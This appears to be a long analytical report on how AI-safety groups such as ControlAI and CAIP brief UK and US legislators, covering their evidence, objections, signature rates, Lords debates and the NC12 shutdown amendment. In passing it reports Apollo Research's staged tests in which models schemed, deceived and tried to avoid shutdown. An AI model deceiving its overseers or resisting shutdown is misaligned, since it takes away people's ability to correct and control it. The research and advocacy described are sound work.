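A legislator may accept all this and still have more urgent things to do. García Martínez therefore brings evidence that the public cares. In a YouGov poll commissioned with ControlAI, 79% of people in the UK supported creating an AI regulator and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. She says policymakers have generally responded well to the poll, though some pay more attention to polls than others.

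Such questions are easy to agree with because they mention no trade-off. Torres's paper includes a more useful one from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. In that survey, 80% of Americans supported safety rules even if the rules slowed AI development. Even this result doesn't show that people would change their vote over AI, or rank it above housing or health care.

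Press cuttings have the same purpose, and the parliamentarian can keep them. García Martínez usually brings several recent articles, and more often than not the parliamentarian asks to keep them as soon as she takes them out. Coverage in *The Times* or the *Financial Times* also suggests that the subject is respectable enough to raise in public.

Her research example is a December 2024 paper on whether leading AI models could scheme, by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo summarized the main results in a video under two minutes long, and *The Times* reported them under a headline about ChatGPT trying to stop itself from being shut down. The example shows a legislator that deception is more than theoretical. But Apollo's researchers staged the situations, giving a model a goal and then letting it discover that its developers meant to thwart that goal. The results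 show what a model can do under those conditions, but they give little indication of how often models deceive in ordinary use.

One example is enough for a short meeting, but it soon goes out of date. García Martínez advises advocates to look for newer studies. By autumn 2026, advocates could also cite real incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### The leave-behind paper

The advocate leaves a document so that the legislator can check a point later or a staffer can brief a colleague who missed the meeting. Torres's version, last updated in April 2026, is four pages long. The first page has the extinction statement, some of its signatories, quotations from company heads and four polls. The second describes how quickly AI is improving, and the third lists cases of models deceiving people or resisting shutdown, followed by press headlines. The last page contains the requests.

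A table on that page lists products with federal safety requirements, including nuclear reactors, children's toys and dog food, next to kinds of AI that have none. The table is easy to remember and fits the slogan that a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer, but it leaves out state laws and a company's ordinary liability for harm.

Torres makes a more serious slip in the figures. The first page correctly attributes an estimate of a 10–25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe" to Amodei, but the last page attributes that range to all "the CEOs building these systems." A staffer who notices this might reasonably question the other numbers.

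Four pages may also be too long. Orpheus and hath recount that Orpheus arrived in Washington in 2023 without a short handout and started bringing a printed page about the Center for AI Safety and its regulatory ideas only halfway through the trip. In hindsight, Orpheus would have brought one sooner and made the Center's response to the government consultation much shorter than its 20-odd pages. Staffers also liked business cards, which Orpheus hadn't brought.

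### Questions first, and demonstrations

Orpheus's meetings in 2023 were much less scripted than ControlAI's. Orpheus typically began by asking whether the staffer had questions about AI or would rather hear about Orpheus's work. Most staffers preferred Orpheus to start. Orpheus then described the Center, outlined some ideas for regulation and paused for questions.

Some staffers asked more about extinction. Others wanted to know what to do about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many needed basic facts, such as what a large language model is and how many companies were building the most advanced ones. In some of the best meetings, staffers described their own office's work on AI.

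This approach suited Orpheus, who had come partly to find out what congressional offices thought and to get reactions to some policy ideas. But a staffer who has only just heard of a danger is unlikely to ask about it, and half an hour on deepfakes might leave no time for loss of control. ControlAI's format ensures that everyone hears the main argument, but the advocate may learn less. García Martínez tries to compensate by asking parliamentarians about their own concerns and letting them talk, even when she later has to steer the conversation back.

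CAIP tried showing the risks instead. For its demonstration day in February 2025, 14 university teams brought interactive demonstrations to Capitol Hill for congressional staffers, according to Green-Lowe. Bill Foster, a House member, toured the exhibits for half an hour, which gave him about two minutes at each if he stopped at every one.

A demonstration could help with people like the staffer who thought ChatGPT was only good for recipes. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better gut feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch. But a demonstration can only show what AI does today, so the visitor still has to accept an argument about much more capable systems. Demonstrating a familiar harm, such as a convincing fake voice, might also draw attention away from extinction. A demonstration takes far more organising than a meeting, too. However, the students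 were constituents of various members and could speak to those offices as voters.

### Common objections

García Martínez sometimes hears that the heads of AI companies are exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She considers this a fair concern, but replies that scientists without the same financial interest are also worried, and that Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. Some employees were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are all marketing, though it doesn't show that the scientists are right.

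The volunteer's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* adds a weaker argument, that companies wanting investment would play the risks down. It is weaker because a warning that a product could end civilisation also advertises how powerful the product is. The warning could also help a company if it led to rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. JD Vance has similarly argued that regulation would entrench the existing technology companies. An advocate would do better to concede that the companies may have mixed motives and rest the case on the independent scientists.

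Another parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Nobody will say yes, but a sceptic could answer that regulators are not perfect either. A stronger reply draws on Green-Lowe's account of competition between AI companies, in which no firm wants to fall behind by holding back a product. A board that pauses a project may lose the market to a rival, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people to whom the board owes nothing.

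The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* has volunteers say that OpenAI's board "tried to slow down" and was overridden within days. This refers to November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned less than a week later. The board said it dismissed him because he had not been consistently candid with it, and did not mention slowing down. The episode is still enough to support the advocate's point, because it shows that a board can lose a struggle with its chief executive.

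Some legislators are defeatist. One asked García Martínez how anybody could manage something as powerful as AI when governments had not even managed to get videos of suicides taken off the internet. She replies that this is why they should act now, since nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That addresses the worry that legislators always arrive too late, but acting sooner won't fix the other part of the objection, that governments are bad at controlling technology companies. The advocate also needs to explain why AI would be easier to police than videos. One reason, according to Torres, is that training the most advanced systems takes specialised chips from a supply chain with few suppliers.

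The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* also tells volunteers to say that drugs, nuclear power and aviation all had standards before deployment. This is fair for civilian nuclear power but misleading for the other two. Congress began regulating civil aviation in 1926, more than 20 years after the first powered flight. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, it required evidence that new drugs were safe. Advocates are asking legislators to act before a disaster, which is harder than these examples suggest.

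The most difficult objection is about China. Staffers raised it with Orpheus in 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz has said that regulation would put the US behind China. The usual first reply is that no country wins if any country builds a superintelligence it cannot control. Volunteers then cite treaties, including START, the nuclear arms treaty between the US and the Soviet Union, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. START is an odd choice as proof that such treaties worked during the Cold War, because the two countries signed it in July 1991, months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The Montreal Protocol is an imperfect comparison because companies could replace the chemicals it covered with safer ones, and nobody is offering governments a substitute for superintelligence.

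In a more careful reply, Green-Lowe argues that CAIP's proposed law would widen the American lead, because its security requirements would make it harder for Chinese developers to copy US technology. He then compares two possibilities. In the first, China acts responsibly, and it is in America's own interest to do the same. In the second, reckless development somehow produces an AI that shares its makers' values, and China is so close behind that the US would lose its lead by spending three extra weeks on testing. He thinks the first is moderately likely and the second very unlikely, because it requires two unlikely things to be true together, so he concludes that the US should do the testing.

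This works fairly well for an audit that takes three weeks. It is much less help to an advocate who wants to halt superintelligence, because a halt could last for years, and a lead that survives three weeks might not survive that long. The comparison also depends on superintelligence being the only thing countries are competing for. A legislator may worry mostly about less powerful AI, which can give one country a military or commercial advantage at another's expense. An advocate can answer that a ban would not cover such systems, but still has to explain how the US would know that China was complying.

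### How plainly to speak of extinction

Advocates disagree about how openly to state their worst fear. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" in its campaign statement after staffers and MPs predicted that nobody would sign it. García Martínez thinks an advocate who believes in the risk helps nobody by concealing it. In her 2026 update she also advises giving every party the same message, since advocates lose people's trust when they are found to be telling others something different. She found this easier than she expected. A parliamentarian's background, such as experience in computing or environmental policy, usually affected the meeting more than their party did.

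Nate Soares of MIRI wants other advocates to be much blunter. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners notice when speakers are embarrassed by their own beliefs and react accordingly. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. In reply, the official expressed more worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

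This is one anecdote about an unnamed politician, and Soares admits that others have suggested such officials just say what their supporters want to hear. His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his blunt book with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

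Soares acknowledges that few celebrities replied to cold emails, most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had agreed to do so in public. That last result may matter more than the endorsements to an advocate who needs a legislator's public commitment. The essay also asks readers to preorder the book.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and the need for strong rules. The friend, who helped write the bill, thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have passed. Soares thought politicians saw it as an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry. In his view, people who believed everyone might die would not ask for annual safety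 reports, and this mismatch made advocates look "fishy".

He acknowledges that the veto fits both explanations. His summary also makes the bill sound weaker than it was, because the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The friend was surprised by the later praise for the book, but still doubted that being franker would have helped the bill, because what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

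The people who favour caution have some evidence too. Green-Lowe reports that CAIP tended to get "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting" when it talked to congressional staffers about banning or pausing superintelligence research, while talking about mandatory audits brought interest and invitations to return. He adds that two congressional AI reports used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk for lack of rigorous evidence.

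But the blank stares were a reaction to a proposed remedy. CAIP was open about its concern with catastrophic risks, including an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Its experience suggests that advocates can describe the danger frankly and do better by asking for something moderate. Soares would object that a moderate request makes the warning less believable. A legislator may well wonder why a threat to everyone's survival calls for an audit, and the advocate needs an answer. One answer, from Green-Lowe, is that an audit law would give the government the staff and information it needs to impose a pause later.

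Orpheus and hath describe the social pressure on advocates in Washington. Orpheus thought some advocates really would lose influence, or "seriousness points", by saying everything they believed, and warned newcomers to consider whether they would sound alarmist. But Orpheus was surprised by how strongly the AI policy community discouraged directness, and thought this had slowed useful work. In the 2023 meetings, Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control and superintelligence as part of a longer list of threats and rarely made them the main point. Staffers were less sceptical than Orpheus expected, and a few volunteered that they were worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Orpheus would probably emphasise these risks more if doing it again.

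Much of the disagreement is about tone. Soares says that by "cowardice" he means leaving out the content of the message, and he accepts that arrogance puts people off. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* thought Soares's better examples worked because they left the other person free to disagree. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* tells volunteers not to "lead with doom", but has them show the legislator a signed statement about human extinction within two minutes. Quoting the signatories lets volunteers raise the possibility of extinction while sounding calm.

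ControlAI's results are a good reason for an advocate in Westminster to mention extinction when seeking a signature on a statement. Randomly assigning similar legislators to hear a blunt or a softened description of the risk would settle which works better, but nobody has done this. The British and American advocates met different people in different years and asked them for different things.

### Whether stories work better than expert information

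*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a large experiment on how to interest legislators in AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting each legislator to a webinar that December. They randomly varied whether the email offered a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only some background on the think tank. They also varied whether it stressed technological competition or ethics. This made six versions, each sent to roughly 1,200 offices if the offices were divided evenly.

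One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match, and another was about the growing competition between the US and China. The researchers counted clicks on the material, clicks on the webinar registration link, and webinar attendance. Compared with the control, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Although the figure for stories was higher, the researchers concluded only that stories were as effective as expert information. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true of both parties.

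These are relative increases. If 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, for example, between 13 and 14 would have engaged with a story. Some of the gain may have come simply from offering something to read about AI, since the control email linked only to the think tank's website.

Legislators engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The second finding suggests that newcomers to the subject are a good audience, though there are probably fewer of them now. The researchers sent their emails a year before ChatGPT came out, when most legislators had heard little about AI.

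The result gives some support to García Martínez's mix of expert names, a simple explanation and a newspaper story. It doesn't do much to settle the dispute over frankness, because the emails were about competition and ethics, not extinction. Police did arrest Robert Williams, but an advocate warning of extinction has no actual case to describe and has to use laboratory tests and smaller incidents.

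Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes experiments with emails to legislators about substance use. Including the sender's own story increased clicks on a fact sheet, but including someone else's did not help and sometimes reduced engagement. If the same is true of AI, a volunteer might do better to explain why they became worried about it than to retell a stranger's experience.

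A story can also attract attention without winning support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies. Schiff and Schiff measured only whether legislators clicked or attended, so an office that opened the story about Williams may still have opposed AI bills. In an experiment closer to what the advocates do, Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 state legislators in person on randomly chosen bills and looked at whether their positions changed. He discusses the experiment in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

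## What advocates ask legislators to do

Legislators who hear that AI could cause human extinction have no obvious next step, whereas they can take a complaint about infrequent local buses to the council or the bus company. García Martínez thinks the threat can seem overwhelming and distant to a lawmaker who can't change much alone. She has suggested actions early in her briefings ever since a parliamentarian facing this problem asked her, "what can I do about it?"

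An advocate may ask a legislator for a favour that takes a minute or for an attempt to change the law. The table lists the usual requests, or asks, roughly in order of how much they require of the legislator.

| Ask | What it does in the legislature | What it costs the legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a colleague | Gets the advocate another meeting, with no public record | A minute, and some embarrassment if the meeting goes badly |
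| Host an event | Gets the advocate a room in the building and an invitation that colleagues may trust | Staff time and a visible link with the group |
| Sign a statement | Puts a position on record but changes no rule | Having to defend the position to voters, colleagues and reporters |
| Put a question to a minister | Makes the government state its view publicly | One of a limited number of chances, if the question is oral |
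| Speak in a debate | Puts an argument on record, usually with a minister replying | Preparation, and taking a position in one's own words |
| Co-sponsor a bill | Shows that the bill has support, though it still needs time or a committee's attention | Answering for particular legal wording |
| Table an amendment | Proposes new wording for a bill that is already moving | Drafting, finding supporters and perhaps opposing one's own party |

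The order varies by legislator. A British member can submit a written question in a few minutes without taking a position, so a cautious one may prefer that to signing a statement. Ministers can do very little on this list for a campaign because they have to support government policy in public, so a group collecting signatures has to rely mostly on backbenchers and peers.

Cabinet members don't sit in Congress, so its members question officials at committee hearings or by letter, rather than through questions to ministers. A committee can also invite advocates to testify, as Canada's parliament has done. Miotti, again writing as Andrea, credits ControlAI's work with a series of Canadian hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. He testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI. A hearing gives advocates far more time than a briefing does and puts their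 evidence on the public record.

### What ControlAI's statement says

In its British campaign, ControlAI made smaller requests of legislators first and more demanding ones later. lgonza and their co-author describe the campaign as a funnel that runs from outreach to a briefing, a signature, a public statement in the member's own words, and finally action in Parliament.

The campaign statement that members sign is three paragraphs long. It first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It then says that specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services, and warns that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Finally, it says that the UK can secure the benefits and mitigate the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation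 on the most powerful AI systems".

The statement opens by reporting that experts have said AI could cause extinction, which a member can endorse without sharing that belief. lgonza and a co-author describe the signatories as recognising an extinction risk. García Martínez is closer to the text when she says that they acknowledged the concern about one.

The request for regulation is also mild. It doesn't specify any rules, and Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party. The statement's strongest claim is that superintelligence "would" compromise security, not just that it could. Anyone who believes this has a reason to want superintelligence stopped, but the statement contains no call for a ban.

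ControlAI asked for a public signature first because it wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that legislators would know about the danger and also know that their colleagues knew, which a private conversation cannot achieve. García Martínez also regards a signature as verifiable evidence that a legislator understands the issue, cares about it and wants others to know. Signing is also a small request, since a busy legislator doesn't have to draft anything or find time in the parliamentary schedule.

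The first signatories took a greater risk than later ones because they had few colleagues to point to. According to lgonza and the co-author, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI when the campaign began. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to get. The number of supporters then rose steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50. After that, each new signature took less effort because supporters were introducing their colleagues and more constituents were writing in.

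She wrote in February 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". That may be true of speeches and press coverage, but the rate of new signatures seems to have slowed. ControlAI had roughly two dozen signatories in mid-May 2025, judging by the success rate it gave then, and more than 100 by December, a gain of about 11 a month. It had 125 by 5 May 2026, a gain of about five a month. Perhaps the most receptive members had already signed, or the advisers were spending more of their time helping existing supporters to act.

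### How many legislators sign after a briefing

Of the 125 signatories in May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The 125 made up about one in 14 of the UK's roughly 1,700 legislators. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after this count, so some of the 32 may have left office.

ControlAI also reports a conversion rate, the share of legislators who do what an advocate asks after a meeting. In May 2025, García Martínez wrote that 1 in 3 of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported the campaign when they heard a clear request. She had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians by then. Andrea later gave a rate of about 1 in 2 for December 2024 to January 2026.

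lgonza and the co-author put the rate at about 48.5% in May 2026 and explain how ControlAI calculates it. It covers only legislators who did not already support the campaign before the meeting. It also excludes people who signed without a meeting, either by email or in person before the meeting had started.

Some of the 125 signatories signed without having a meeting first, so dividing 125 by the 160 or so meetings, which gives a much higher figure of 78%, does not measure how often meetings led to signatures. The 160 also counts meetings rather than legislators who had a chance to say yes. By García Martínez's own count, she had held more than 150 meetings by February 2026, but only 140 were first briefings, and 14 of those were with staffers alone.

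At the 48.5% rate, the 160 meetings would have produced only about 78 signatures, even if all of them had been first briefings of legislators who had not yet signed. By this rough estimate, at least 47 or so signatures came some other way. lgonza and the co-author attribute just 5 to 10 signatures to emails from the public. Other legislators may have signed on a colleague's recommendation, or as soon as they met the advisers.

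This fits García Martínez's account of interest spreading from one parliamentarian to the next. But it weakens her case that a signature shows understanding, since someone who signs because a trusted colleague did may know much less about AI than someone who sat through a 45-minute briefing.

The rise from a third to nearly a half doesn't necessarily mean that the briefings became more persuasive. A member who heard the case in April 2025 might have signed that autumn, too late for the first figure. Later meetings also came more often through introductions from supporters, who probably recommended colleagues likely to agree. García Martínez did not say whether the 1 in 3 excluded the same people as the later rate. Both rates cover only legislators who were willing to take a meeting, so a group can't expect half of a parliament to sign.

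The sources also disagree about when the campaign began. In her 2026 update, García Martínez says that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking them to support the statement in September 2024, but later in it she dates the systematic briefings from November. Her earlier account says "late 2024". Andrea's results start in December 2024, as do those of lgonza and the co-author, who count 16 months to 5 May 2026. The start date doesn't affect the conversion rate, but it does affect any estimate of the campaign's speed. ControlAI gained nearly eight signatories a month on the 16-month count, or just over six a month counting from September.

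### From regulation to prohibition

In its statement, ControlAI asks for regulation, but the group wants a prohibition on superintelligence. García Martínez says the conversations turned to policy as parliamentarians came to understand the issue better. ControlAI then argued for prohibiting superintelligence for the foreseeable future, on the grounds that nobody can develop it safely or control it. In December 2025 some MPs called for such a prohibition in debates and opinion articles, and MPs also asked about extinction risk in committee meetings.

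Starting with a broad statement and following it with a narrower demand makes it easier to gather supporters, including people who might have refused to sign a call for a ban. But it also means that the 125 signatures do not measure support for a ban. A minister could reasonably reply that most signatories had asked only for the regulation that Labour had promised. ControlAI needed members to go further than the statement, and they had several chances to do so in the House of Lords in early 2026.

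On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate in Grand Committee, where peers meet away from the main chamber and do not vote. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, and quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He called the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the parliamentary record.

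Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, another Conservative, acknowledged AI's promise in medicine but thought it would be "mad" to ignore the dangers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records that he pointed to the Nobel Prize winners among the people who built the technology, a reason close to the opening of ControlAI's statement. The debate also reached peers who had never met an advocate, because the House of Lords Library prepared a background briefing for it.

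The Labour peer Lord Hunt obtained the second debate, held on 29 January, this time in the main chamber. He asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. His question was much closer to ControlAI's aim than the statement is. He began by thanking the group for its support, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked ControlAI. She thought that two debates within a month were a strong sign of growing concern. But lgonza and the co-author credit ControlAI with leading the effort that brought about both, which makes the debates weaker evidence of that concern. Still, the peers who spoke had to decide for themselves that the subject was worth a speech.

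Some wanted the moratorium Lord Hunt had asked about. The Bishop of Hereford, a Church of England bishop who sits in the Lords, urged the government to support one (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI*, 2026). Another peer agreed that a moratorium would be "highly desirable" but did not expect one soon. This peer argued that the US will not regulate AI development while Donald Trump is president and would probably obstruct other countries that tried (transcript on Westminster Brief).

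The government did not offer Lord Hunt or ControlAI a moratorium. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied, spoke of AI's potential for science, public services and economic growth. According to Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, the minister argued that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI. Advocates can answer this as they answer the objection about China, but a government that doubts a moratorium is achievable may well prefer more influence over the technology.

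Peers also put shorter questions to ministers. On 26 January Lord Hunt, with whom ControlAI was working, asked about superintelligence, and the government answered that people were still debating how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government expected it to arrive and what it would do to the country. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), Lord Leong, answering for the government, again mentioned the disagreement but added that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. He said this would significantly affect the economy and national security, and promised to legislate "where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation.

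None of these answers committed the government to anything new. But advocates can quote a minister's words to the next legislator, as García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle on losing control of AI.

MPs have a similar forum in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister gives the final speech and nobody can call a vote. Alex Sobel, who had already tried to change the law, used a debate there to name two kinds of emergency that need long-term planning, one involving climate and nature and the other involving AI and data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

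### Amendment NC12

On 18 March 2026 Sobel tabled New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. He had drafted it with ControlAI's input. Amending a government bill has an advantage over introducing a new one, because the government has already found time for the bill and wants it to pass.

Eleven other MPs put their names to NC12: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. They included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, both of whom had signed ControlAI's statement. About 46 MPs had signed that statement, so even if all 12 of NC12's supporters were among them, they would make up only about a quarter. MPs were evidently much more willing to sign a statement than to back a specific legal power, although some may not have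 been asked to back NC12.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have allowed the government to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems it runs. The powers would not have existed until the government made those regulations.

A minister could have used the powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure in important computer networks. The failure also had to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of one of the following:

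- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

The regulations would have had to make data centre operators keep the equipment needed for a shutdown, give the minister a secure way to reach them, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to comply would have been a criminal offence, and the regulations could have let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves.

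NC12 would also have put some limits on ministers. After ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have had to explain it to Parliament within seven days and seek a debate in both Houses. If officials stepped in to enforce the rules against a company, it could have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the requirements or ordered compensation.

NC12 addresses superintelligence only near the end. It would have required the Secretary of State to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of systems that could "escape human oversight". lgonza and the co-author call NC12 the first proposed UK legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. That description fits the reporting duty, but NC12 would not have stopped anyone from developing superintelligence.

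The shutdown power would have missed some of the cases that worry advocates most. It would have applied only to emergencies involving an AI system available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Read literally, that condition excludes a model that escapes from a company's internal tests before release. The power would also have done little against a system running abroad, and most of the largest AI data centres are in the US. Even so, a country that had practised switching off its data centres would be better prepared for various emergencies, including ordinary cyberattacks.

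MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 at report stage, when the whole House considers amendments after a committee has examined a bill. It was one of nearly 20 new clauses in the debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel waited two hours to speak. He argued that having data centres in the UK allowed the government to regulate them.

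MPs voted on only three amendments that day, and NC12 was not one of them, so the bill left the Commons without it. All three lost, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a summary on Labour MP Valerie Vaz's website. One of them, from the Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer, would have created a register of hostile foreign powers. It lost by 258 votes to 151, as Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 25* (2026) records. NC12 would almost certainly have lost too unless the government had supported it. Avoiding a vote at least spared NC12's Labour supporters from having to choose between it and their party.

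The bill then went to the Lords, where peers could propose their own amendments. By late August Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had tabled one to find out whether the bill's rules for digital services covered AI agents and large language models, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). In September Sobel introduced the separate bill that ControlAI had drafted. He and ControlAI had much more say over the wording of this bill, but it lacked the government's time and votes.

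## Whether to bring a concern, a set of principles or a draft bill

ControlAI spent more than a year asking British legislators to acknowledge a danger before it helped one of them write an amendment. CAIP had a complete bill ready within its first year. Other groups have brought a short list of requirements for any acceptable law and left the wording to the legislators.

### Starting with the concern

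Legislators cannot choose between remedies for a danger they have not heard of. Some of the best evidence for starting with the problem comes from Green-Lowe, who went furthest in drafting a remedy. García Martínez quotes him on what CAIP found in Congress. In December 2024 at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later a representative did not know that people can't simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked for materials explaining what a data centre is, so that office was in no position to judge a clause on data centre security.

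Leaving the remedy open also avoids quarrels. García Martínez's example is carbon pricing. People who agree that emissions should fall can still disagree about whether to tax them or cap them and let companies trade permits, and then about exemptions, timing and what to do with the money. A group that has said only that the danger is real won't lose a supporter over such details. ControlAI's broad statement attracted far more MPs than NC12, which included a specific shutdown power.

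But concern can fade before anybody acts on it. Green-Lowe thinks this happened after warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman alarmed Congress in spring 2023. In his view, the AI safety movement wasted the opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy to offer nor the people to argue for one. He was raising money for a group that offered both. He also blames Congress's later inaction on wars, leadership struggles, the budget and the presidential election, which would have held up a well-drafted bill too.

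Some senators tried to fill the gap themselves. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023 but had not turned it into a bill when Green-Lowe wrote in 2025. Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a two-page framework in April 2024 and had a bill by that December. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, the bill would have created an office to review AI models for national security risks, required developers to follow standards for security and adversarial testing, and prohibited them from deploying risky models.

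Green-Lowe objects that the bill covered only people misusing AI to make weapons of mass destruction, not AI that acts against human interests on its own. When an advocate leaves the remedy to a legislator's office, the office also decides which part of the problem to solve.

### Principles in a letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, and its minority leader, Chuck Schumer. Senators were then working on a framework for governing AI. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, calls for a law that meets three requirements:

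- The government, not the AI companies, sets mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors examine advanced models, and companies cannot opt out.
- Federal law sets a floor, so that states can add stricter rules and Congress does not replace strong state laws with weaker national ones.

The signatories describe these demands as the minimum they would expect. Near the end, they add that whistleblower protections and extra rules on children's use of chatbots also deserve attention. Legislators can infer that the coalition would be more willing to trade away these last two.

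The letter omits most of what a statute needs. It does not define advanced AI, name the agency that would write the standards, or set a penalty for breaking them. These omissions probably made it much easier for the signatories to agree. They include the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. FLI and Malo Bourgon of MIRI also signed, although both organisations want superintelligence stopped, a demand the letter does not include. ControlAI and PauseAI US did not sign.

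Congress already had plenty of legislative text by then. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which appeared in June. The draft would require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, and would provide for outside audits and whistleblower protection. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, and Altman met congressional leaders the same week, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

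With so many drafts in circulation, a legislator may have more use for a way to judge them than for another draft. The FRONTIER Act, another proposal from July, shows how much the letter helps with that. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the act would require each very large developer to hire a government-licensed verifier, which seems to meet the letter's demand for compulsory independent audits.

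It is harder to tell whether the bill meets the demand for government standards. The verifier would assess whether the company's own safety framework and practices achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, so the answer depends largely on who decides what is acceptable. A supporter and a critic of the bill could both claim to be following the letter. Negotiators will probably have to settle this point, and the letter contains no wording for it.

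The demand to preserve state laws is easier to apply. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a complete draft bill for Congress that combines transparency rules with a three-year national "learning period" meant to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations. A staffer could see at once that the draft conflicts with the letter.

### CAIP's complete bill

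The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its model legislation, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. The bill would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. CAIP's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also lists provisions for permits, AI hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protections.

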